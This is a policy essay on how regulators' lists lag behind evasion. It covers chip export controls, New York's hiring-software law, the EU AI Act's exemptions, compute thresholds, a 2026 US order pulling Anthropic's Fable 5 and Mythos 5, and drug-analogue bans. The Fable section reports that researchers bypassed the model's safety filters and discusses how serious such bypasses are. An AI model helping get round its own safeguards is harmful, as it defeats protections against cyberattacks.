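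Officials had also created doubt about an existing control. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that after the Bureau decided in May 2025 not to enforce a separate, worldwide chip rule, exporters began to ask whether they still needed this licence. A year later, the Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that they did.

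### Relabelling hiring software

Some chip rules depend on how a firm describes a product or its use. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shoppers see. A company could say it was renting chips for recommendations and then train a language model on them, and the data centre would have to find out what its customer was doing. The 2023 rule exempts chips with a performance score below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, although a gaming chip can do AI work in a server rack. Aarne and Petrie think governments could tolerate a similar exemption in an international agreement, because inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably notice anyone collecting gaming chips in large numbers.

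Relabelling is much easier when the law depends on how a firm uses a tool internally. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or classifies job applicants. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. But the law applies only if the employer uses the output "to substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined this narrowly, to cover only employers that rely on the score alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule conclusions that people reached in other ways.

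Suppose a retailer buys software that scores applicants from 1 to 100. If its recruiters interview only those above 80, it needs an audit. If they consider the score alongside the CV and a short phone call, and the retailer says that each counts equally, it doesn't need one, even though the software is the same. The recruiters may weigh the three factors equally, or they may be busy and follow the score. The retailer decides which description is true, and it does not have to tell anyone or write down its reasons.

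In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were following the law. Their 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a hiring tool, so fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit. The researchers could not tell whether the rest had broken the law, a condition they call "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might consider its tool outside the law, or might be ignoring its duties.

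Nearly all the published audits reported *impact ratios* above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American discrimination cases often use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, below which a difference deserves attention. The tools might be that fair. But an employer that sees a poor result also has a strong reason to decide that its software never substantially assisted anyone, because publishing the result could invite a lawsuit under older discrimination laws. The sample is too small and self-selected to distinguish between these explanations.

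The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city was also missing possible violations it could have seen. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors called the city's information line about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls went to the wrong place. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool they never learn about. Weak enforcement therefore explains some of the silence Wright and colleagues recorded, but better inspectors would still have trouble disproving an employer's account of how much weight its recruiters gave a score.

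Legislators could have dropped this test and covered any tool that scores or ranks applicants, which an inspector can check by looking at the software. The law already excludes spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters by name, which addresses any worry they may have had about catching trivial programs. Most of the gap came from choosing a poor test. A general duty not to discriminate would apply however much weight the recruiters gave the score, so the retailer would gain less from relabelling, but someone would still have to discover the bias.

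### The AI Act's exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act contains a similar exemption. A system on the high-risk list in Annex III escapes the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. To qualify, its provider must intend it for at least one of four limited roles:

- performing a narrow procedural task
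- improving the result of something a person has already done
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the results
- preparing for an assessment that Annex III covers

A program that sorts incoming documents by type for an immigration office probably deserves the exemption. A firm that sells software for judging asylum claims might be tempted to seek the same exemption by saying that its product only "prepares" the file.

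The role depends on the system's *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, so the provider has considerable control over whether its product counts as high-risk. That control is limited because regulators look at the instructions, technical documentation and advertising together. If a firm writes "for preparatory use only" in the manual but promises customers "faster asylum decisions" on its website, regulators can use the website as evidence against it. A more careful firm would use the same modest description everywhere and leave customers to discover what else the product can do. A customer who then uses the product for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties under Article 25, but this does little to protect an asylum seeker if the customer never realises it has those duties.

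The exemption is still harder to abuse than New York's. An Annex III system that *profiles* people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their performance at work, is always high-risk. Most software that ranks job applicants does this, so the New York retailer's supplier could not use Article 6(3) even if recruiters gave the score little weight. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before selling the system and show it to authorities on request. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database. Researchers in New York had no comparable record to check. An authority that disagrees with the assessment can order the provider to follow the high-risk rules, and can fine it for misclassifying the system to avoid them.

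No authority has tested any of this, because Article 6 is in the part of the Act that legislators postponed to December 2027. The European Commission can add, change or remove the conditions by delegated act, and it has to publish guidelines with examples, which should make some descriptions harder to defend. But the exemption is needed partly because Annex III lists broad uses, and some products within each are harmless. If legislators removed the exemption, the firm that sorts documents would have to meet the same requirements as one that recommends which asylum claims to refuse.

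### Training-compute thresholds

Compute thresholds for general-purpose models are attractive partly because they are harder to avoid by relabelling a system. California's 2025 frontier law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's 10^25. It counts any later fine-tuning towards the total and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Researchers usually estimate the compute needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

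training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet V3 competed with leading American models of the time. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, chips that had fallen below the threshold of another list.

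DeepSeek probably gave little thought to European or Californian law. It had a limited supply of chips and used them efficiently. Other developers can get strong results from modest training by using better data or by training a small model on the answers of a large one. They can also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, which uses computing power that doesn't count toward a training threshold. Unlike Nvidia with the A800, a developer does not have to build a worse product to stay below the threshold. These techniques also save money, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a developer had adopted them to avoid regulation.

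Each year, a fixed threshold also covers more models that nobody needs to worry about. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need about seven million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost around $14 million, which a medium-sized company could afford, and newer chips lower the cost. As the most capable models improve, a model trained with just over 10^25 operations may look ordinary.

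Aarne and Petrie defend compute thresholds against the complaint about efficiency. Improvements that make small training runs more productive usually help large ones too, so the developers with the most computing power are likely to keep their lead and can use it to build defences. Regulators can then follow the frontier as it moves instead of restricting every model that reaches a fixed level of ability. This argument is stronger when the worry is a model that can overcome every existing defence, because the largest training runs are the most likely to produce one. It is weaker when the worry is a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen. Any model above a certain level of skill poses that danger, and a larger model removes it only if someone uses it to build a working defence in time.

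The two laws differ most in how officials can correct them. The European Commission can change its threshold, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as the model's test results and how many businesses use it. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. California's Department of Technology may only recommend new definitions, in yearly reports due from January 2027, and the legislature would have to adopt them. If a developer in California trained an unusually dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations, the frontier law would not cover it until legislators changed the definition. The Commission could act much sooner on a dangerous model below its own threshold of 10^25, but it would first have to learn what the model could do, and a provider that expects to stay below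 that threshold does not have to notify it.

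## Orders against items that are not on the list

Export law gives American officials several ways to restrict a product without first adding it to the Commerce Control List. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of them against two of the world's most capable AI models, and both were offline that night.

### Three routes to an unlisted item

Under Section 744.22 of the export regulations, the end-use and end-user rules also cover sales to military-intelligence services in China, Russia and certain other countries. These rules depend on what an exporter knows, so a company that sells translation software to a Beijing distributor needs no licence under this section if it has no reason to suspect that the distributor supplies those services.

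An is-informed letter removes that defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells the company that it sees an unacceptable risk, and the company then needs a licence, whatever it believed about the buyer. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the requirement binds immediately because the Bureau does not have to publish a draft and invite comments first.

The third route is 0Y521, a temporary category on the Control List for items that the Bureau wants to restrict before it has worked out a permanent entry. Each control lapses after a year unless the Bureau renews it, normally no more than twice. The 2020 control on software for analysing satellite images was in this category and lasted the full three years.

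| | Whom it binds | Public? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **End-use and end-user rules** | Every exporter who knows of the forbidden use or user | Yes | No set date |
| **Is-informed letter** | The company that receives it | Usually not | No set date |
| **0Y521 entry** | Every exporter of the item | Yes | After a year, unless renewed |

Commerce has sent letters about chips and chipmaking equipment fairly regularly, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that public restrictions often follow the letters. In August 2022, Commerce sent a letter about Nvidia's A100 less than two months before the first published chip rule.

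On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. According to Nvidia's securities filing six days later, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect speed, and officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The letter immediately closed the gap in the rules on memory bandwidth, nine months before the Bureau put a bandwidth figure into its published policy. But a rival chipmaker could not have found that limit in the regulations.

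### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public and had filters that blocked many hacking-related requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

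Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy also stressed on the call that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without further details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

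In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model to any destination worldwide or giving any foreign person access to it. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, and it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access.

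Lutnick loosened the order two weeks later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that let Anthropic give Mythos to organisations named in an annex, to those organisations' foreign staff and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable stayed blocked, and Lutnick kept the right to change the annex at any time. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

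### Two accounts of the risk

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the government's account. He said a partner trusted by both sides had got past Fable's safeguards, and officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration issued the order "reluctantly" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). Sacks considered the bypass serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. Other officials called the controls a last resort, according to Fortune (2026). Sacks also denied that the order was linked to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

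Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), by contrast, says that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already public. It adds that other models on the market could find the same flaws without any bypass. After further tests, Anthropic reported that Fable had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model it tested could do the same, including some much weaker ones. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

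The two sides agree that a bypass existed and that officials asked for a withdrawal before they ordered one, but they disagree about how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little. It does not establish what a different bypass might have released, and Anthropic itself describes Mythos, which runs on the same underlying model, as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. An official who saw one filter fail could reasonably have worried about further failures, but Commerce has not published a test that supports that wider worry.

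The settlement is consistent with both accounts. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Officials can point out that Anthropic fixed the fault once it had to, and Anthropic can reply that it would have done so anyway, without losing its two best models for more than two weeks.

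### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of Section 1758 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It gave Commerce grounds to restrict two models in a day, even though Commerce had not finished the list of technologies that Section 1758 requires. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, presumably referring to interim controls, since the Bureau attributes 46 ordinary controls to Section 1758.

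The second power, 15 CFR 744.22(b), allows is-informed letters where an item might reach foreign military intelligence. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to such users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis. But the rule names particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner, including a Canadian programmer in Toronto. The firm knows of no precedent for applying the rule so broadly.

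Critics also doubt that using Fable involves an export. A user in Toronto sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but doesn't receive the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the Bureau lacked this power.

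Rozenshtein nevertheless finds the legal basis plausible on its face. The model's weights, the numbers that make it up, fit the definition of technology best. But controlling only the weights would not affect ordinary users. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including some of the people needed to fix the fault. Commerce could also argue that a model's answers count as technology when they contain information necessary for a cyberattack. That would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, so the legal argument depends on how well the filters worked, which is disputed.

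The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place before the letter and that the law required none. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler also said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He added that CAISI, not the Bureau, carries out such assessments.

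### Questions without answers

Two Democratic and two Republican House members put twelve questions to Lutnick on 18 June. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for the evidence behind the order, the criteria for lifting it, and any results from testing rival models against the same standard. They also asked whether Commerce followed the interagency and public notice process that Section 4817 sets out for emerging technologies. They wanted answers by 26 June, but no written reply appears to be public. Kessler's testimony covered the interagency question and part of the question about who did the testing. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House.

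Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company filed the suit on 23 June and called the harm to its business "existential". Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It had few other arguments available, because the Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies.

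Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, so a judge had little left to suspend. No ruling appears to have followed by early December. An article in Just Security had predicted, days before the order, that courts would immediately block any licensing of AI models without a plausible basis in statute, but that prediction remains untested.

### The price of speed

The shutdown came less than five hours after the letter and only three days after Fable's release. The EU took two years and eight months after ChatGPT came out to apply duties to general-purpose models. An order of this kind nearly eliminates list lag once officials decide to act.

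By acting without a list, the government gave up most of what makes a list fair. Anthropic had no way to look up how serious a bypass had to be before the government would withdraw a model, and it had shown Fable to officials before the launch. A list would also have covered every model with the same abilities. Jassy had raised concerns about all the leading developers, but only Anthropic received a letter, and Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because officials used no formal testing process or agreed thresholds. It adds that the government's strained relationship with Anthropic makes it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of the company.

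Officials may still be right to act on thin evidence. Suppose that withdrawing a model costs its users $20 million a day, and that leaving a dangerous one online would cost the public $400 million a day. Officials should withdraw the model if they see more than one chance in 20 that it is dangerous. But if they always acted at exactly that level of confidence, 19 out of 20 orders would withdraw a safe model. Each order would be defensible when issued, and the total loss would depend on how soon officials corrected the mistakes. An unnecessary order would cost $360 million if it lasted 18 days and $100 million if it lasted five.

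The speed also depends on the developer being able to switch the model off. A company loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The same letter to the developer of an open model could stop it from distributing more copies, but would not recall copies people had already downloaded.

### From one letter to informal licensing

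Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement and set up a voluntary framework for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the broad launch had to wait for officials' go-ahead in July. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal".

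Adam Conner's August article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Officials now influence what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the executive order as involuntary pre-approval in practice. The White House disputes this. An official denied that it approves private companies' releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

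The White House finished the framework in August but did not plan to publish it. It went through the text with some companies, but companies it had not invited knew nothing of the contents, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the documents in September (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

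The evidence for informal licensing is strong, though it comes from only two companies. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, but it agreed to limit its launch while Anthropic's best public model was still offline. Anthropic's position depends on commitments to the government that apply to nobody else, including detecting security risks, reporting malicious activity and working on standards for future releases. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce can bring back the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change, and that Lutnick's final letter does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal.

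### Safeguards that keep the speed

A short expiry date would do most to limit the harm from mistaken orders. Lutnick's order ran "until further notice", so Anthropic had to persuade officials to lift it. If it had lapsed after ten days, officials would have had to show they had good enough evidence to renew it. The year allowed under 0Y521 is too long, because a rival can overtake a leading model within months. Expiry dates achieve little if renewal is routine. But a company might wait for a short order to expire without fixing anything, so officials would need to be able to renew it if the fault remained.

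Published reasons would give other developers some notice. Commerce could not have described the bypass in detail without teaching it to attackers, but it could have published the standard it applied. Anthropic and several partners are drafting one possible standard, which scores a bypass on four points: how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Commerce could publish the scores and show the evidence to Congress in a classified session, which the four House members had offered to attend. But a bypass scores low on the first point if weaker models can do what it makes possible, and Anthropic made that argument in its defence in June. The standard may well be the right test, but the government should not adopt it just because the companies proposed it.

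Reviewing an order after it is issued need not slow the first decision. State, Defense and Energy could examine a letter within a week of its issue, much as they already examine licence applications. Courts are more independent but usually slower. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's blacklisting in March and won in late August (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, an appeals court upheld a parallel measure under a different law. A judge can suspend an order within days, but only if the judge has some idea of the government's reasons. Conner wants Congress to consider a clear but temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The override would probably matter least, since Congress would rarely vote before a short-term order expired.

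These safeguards would not by themselves make the government treat rival developers alike. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish technical limits for AI models under 0Y521, and a statute could make that the only way to extend a letter. The letter would bind one company for a few days, and to continue the restriction, the Bureau would have to describe the dangerous ability in terms that apply to every developer. That would have been hard in June because, if Anthropic's tests are right, a description of what Fable did would also have covered many rival models.

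## What drug and chemical weapons law shows

Drug sellers have spent decades altering molecules to stay off official lists, much as Nvidia altered its chips, and legislators have tried several ways of stopping them. One is to ban a whole family of drugs with a general definition. In February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used such a definition in an emergency order that temporarily banned opioids related to fentanyl, a painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. Congress made the ban permanent more than seven years later, using the same definition.

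### From single names to a blanket ban

The oldest method is to list each drug by name. Before the DEA can list one permanently, the US health department must evaluate it on eight factors, including its effects on the body, how people abuse it and the risk to public health. If the department recommends against listing, the DEA cannot list the drug. This protects harmless substances from being listed, but a chemist can have a new variant on sale before officials finish studying the old one. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) relays the complaint that keeping up with fentanyl variants was like a game of "whack-a-mole".

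Temporary orders require less evidence than permanent ones. The DEA can list a drug for two years, and sometimes three, after considering only three of the eight factors. British ministers can ban a drug's supply for 12 months while their advisers study it. In both countries, officials still have to find each drug before they can restrict it.

A family definition covers every substance that differs from a known drug in specified ways. The 2018 order specified five kinds of change to fentanyl's structure, which cover thousands of substances, perhaps including many that nobody has made yet. List lag for those variants would be zero in the earlier model of delay.

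In 1986 Congress had tried a more open-ended rule, the Federal Analogue Act. It treats an unlisted substance meant for human consumption as a listed drug if its structure and its actual, claimed or intended effect are substantially similar to those of a listed drug. Prosecutors have to prove this again in each case, usually with several expert witnesses, and two juries can disagree about the same substance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues*, some drugs may also fail the test because their effects are unpredictable or combine those of several types of drug.

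Britain went furthest in 2016 by banning the supply of anything psychoactive that Parliament had not exempted.

| Type of law | What a prosecutor must prove about the substance | How a seller can respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Named drug**, permanent or temporary | It is the drug on the list | Alter the molecule |
| **Family definition** | Its structure fits the definition | Switch to another family |
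| **Similar-substance law** | It resembles a listed drug in structure and effect | Dispute the resemblance in court |
| **Blanket ban** | It can have a psychoactive effect and is not exempt | Dispute the effect, claim an exemption or sell in secret |

### The ban on fentanyl's relatives

GAO counted law enforcement reports of fentanyl variants that the DEA had not listed by name. The count fell 89%, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019, after an order banned the whole family. The later figure leaves out 5,065 reports of 11 variants that the DEA had listed by name shortly before the order. With those included, the fall is about 17%.

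The smaller figure does not mean that the family ban failed, because the ban was meant to discourage new variants, and old ones can circulate for years after a ban. But GAO counted encounters with drugs, not distinct variants, so its figures are weak evidence of whether the ban discouraged new ones. GAO also did not try to establish what caused the fall. China, a major source of these drugs, imposed its own family ban in May 2019, which makes the effect of the American order even harder to isolate.

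Prosecutors rarely used the family ban at first, bringing eight cases under it by December 2020. Law enforcement officials believed the ban had reduced the incentive to invent variants, while federal public defenders thought it unnecessary because harmful variants were already illegal under the 1986 Act. The small number of cases is consistent with both views.

Traffickers could also simply sell ordinary fentanyl. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* reports that federal fentanyl trafficking cases rose from 895 in the 2019 financial year to 3,639 in 2024, while cases involving its variants rose from 126 to 348. Fentanyl was a controlled drug throughout, so a gap in the list cannot explain most of this trade.

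### Harmless substances and research

A family definition identifies substances by their structure, but the danger comes from what they do in the body. Two close relatives of fentanyl have no potential for abuse, and they fall outside the family ban. Some substances that the ban covers may be equally harmless, or useful as medicines. Health officials told GAO that they were not certain they could ever complete the usual evaluation for the whole family, because it includes substances that nobody has identified. Without that evaluation, the DEA could not make the ban permanent, so Congress had to pass a statute to do so.

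The family ban also means that prosecutors do not have to prove that a substance acts like fentanyl. Defence lawyers and civil rights groups warned that courts could convict people over substances with no harmful effect. By the time of a hearing of the US House of Representatives (2021), more than 100 groups had raised concerns, partly because the ban would expose more defendants to mandatory minimum sentences. One such appeal, Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (2021), also warned of more pretrial detention and wider racial disparities in prisons.

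Scientists raised a different objection, telling GAO that the burden of getting permission to study the family discourages research into both the drugs' dangers and their medical uses. The DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied, and federal review of a complete new application typically took about two months. But researchers also need permission from their state and university, and the whole process can take more than a year.

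The permanent ban, the HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025, addressed the concerns of researchers better than those of defence lawyers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), scientists who already have a DEA registration can now start new work within 30 days of notifying the agency if they have certain federal funding or clearance to test a new drug. But Congress kept the mandatory minimums and did not adopt a federal working group's 2019 recommendation for a fast procedure to remove harmless substances from the ban. A new variant is therefore illegal as soon as someone makes it, and removing a harmless one requires either the full eight-factor evaluation or another act of Congress.

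### One family replaces another

Critics also said that the fentanyl definition would miss dangerous opioids with a different structure. Europe's experience supports this criticism. EUDA's *New psychoactive substances* (2025), a review by the EU's drugs agency, describes 38 fentanyl variants that caused an estimated 285 deaths in Europe between 2012 and 2019. The variants disappeared quickly after the United States, European countries and China restricted them. Nitazenes, another family of potent opioids, took their place. In 2023, nitazenes were involved in 62 of Estonia's 119 drug deaths and 101 of Latvia's 154.

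A third family, the orphines, may now be replacing the nitazenes in the same way. China extended its controls on nitazenes in 2024, and European laboratories have been finding more orphines since the middle of that year. EUDA (2026) reports two orphines in used syringes collected in Riga in 2024. The seven new synthetic opioids that European countries reported in 2025 included both nitazenes and orphines, according to EUDA's *New health risks for Europeans in a fast-moving drug market*.

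Switching to another chemical family can also fail. In July 2021, China banned whole families of synthetic cannabinoids, which are laboratory-made drugs with effects like those of cannabis. The ban cut off Europe's supply of nearly all the known ones. Producers introduced a replacement, but it never became popular. European seizures of synthetic cannabinoid powder fell from 503 kilograms in 2022 to 10 kilograms in 2023. But sellers found other legal alternatives to cannabis. Of the 47 new drugs that countries reported in 2024, 18 were chemically modified versions of compounds from the cannabis plant.

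The EU's early warning system counts drugs that appear in Europe for the first time:

| Year | New substances |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 48 |
| 2012 | 74 |
| 2013 | 81 |
| 2014 | 101 |
| 2015 | 98 |
| 2016 | 66 |
| 2017 | 51 |
| 2024 | 47 |
| 2025 | 50 |

The number of new drugs appearing each year halved after 2014 and has since stayed at around one a week. By the end of 2025, the agency was monitoring 1,050 substances (EUDA, 2026). The agency attributes the fall partly to legal controls, which seems reasonable, but the number of new drugs is a poor measure of harm. Nearly 30 new cathinones, a group of stimulants, appeared each year in 2014 and 2015, but only seven appeared in 2024. Yet the quantity of cathinones that authorities seized or recorded as imports reached a record 37 tonnes in 2023, because producers were selling far more of a few of them.

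### The British blanket ban

Britain banned two generations of synthetic cannabinoids by adding them to its list of illegal drugs, in 2009 and 2013, but by 2016 shops were openly selling a third. The Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since 26 May 2016, was meant to end the need to list each new drug. It bans making, importing or supplying any substance for human consumption that can affect people's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The exemptions include alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already listed under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. Suppliers face up to seven years in prison. Possession for personal use is legal under the Act except in prisons and other places of detention.

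The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Have legislative changes curbed use of ‘legal highs’?* notes that the ban applies regardless of a substance's potential for harm. Officials therefore no longer have to show that a new drug is dangerous before acting against its sellers, but they must show that it is psychoactive, which defendants soon contested.

Most of the early disputes concerned nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. Some sellers argued that it was a medicine and therefore exempt. In 2017, the Court of Appeal rejected this argument for canisters that were not made for medical use and were supplied purely for recreation. Others argued that the gas was not psychoactive within the meaning of the Act, and lost in the same court in 2018. Defendants in synthetic cannabinoid cases said that laboratory tests could not prove an effect on people, but several Crown Court judges accepted the tests. The definition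 was also unclear for some substances. In 2016, the government's drug advisers concluded that poppers, inhaled chemicals that people use for a brief high, fell outside it because they affected the brain only indirectly, and ministers accepted this view at the time.

Proving a case takes preparation even when the law is clear. Forensic scientists must match the sample to a reference sample, and for a new compound the police must commission tests and expert statements before deciding whether to proceed. In Scotland, where the law requires corroboration, the necessary evidence was not ready until May 2017, so enforcement lagged a year behind the ban even though no substance had to be listed first.

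### What the British ban changed

The *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), by Britain's Home Office, found that open sales of the banned drugs had almost ended. Within six months of the ban, police had recorded that 31 shops had closed and 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs. Of 104 British websites that had sold them, 68 had closed or removed the products when the ban began, or said they had, and another 17 said they had moved elsewhere in the EU. Many shops stopped selling the drugs before police took any action, and officials issued only nine formal warning notices nationwide.

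Street dealers took over much of the trade, and a Scottish drugs charity found that prices had risen. By the end of 2017, or March 2018 in Scotland, prosecutors in England, Wales and Scotland had brought 272 prosecutions under the new law and won 183 convictions. In England and Wales, they brought 215 cases under the new law in 2017 and about 42,000 under the older one, a gap partly due to the new law having no general possession offence.

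The review's findings on use and deaths varied between groups:

- **Adults aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales:** the share who had used a new drug in the past year fell from 0.7% to 0.4%. Among people aged 16 to 24, it fell from 2.6% to 1.2%.
- **Nitrous oxide users:** about 2.4% of adults had used the gas in the past year, almost the same as before the ban.
- **Schoolchildren in England:** use among those aged 11 to 15 did not change significantly.
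- **Prisoners in England:** the number of adults in treatment for these drugs in prisons and other secure settings rose by a third, to 4,816.
- **Deaths:** these fell from 42 to 30 in England and Wales in the first year, but rose from 125 to 304 in Scotland.

The fall among adults came almost entirely from people who also used other illegal drugs. They had already shown that they would break the law, so higher prices and scarcity probably deterred them more than the ban itself. The deaths are harder to interpret. The numbers in England and Wales are small, and most of the Scottish deaths also involved drugs such as heroin or methadone. The Home Office had no similar country without the ban to compare against, and the government listed the third generation of cannabinoids under the older law only seven months after the ban began.

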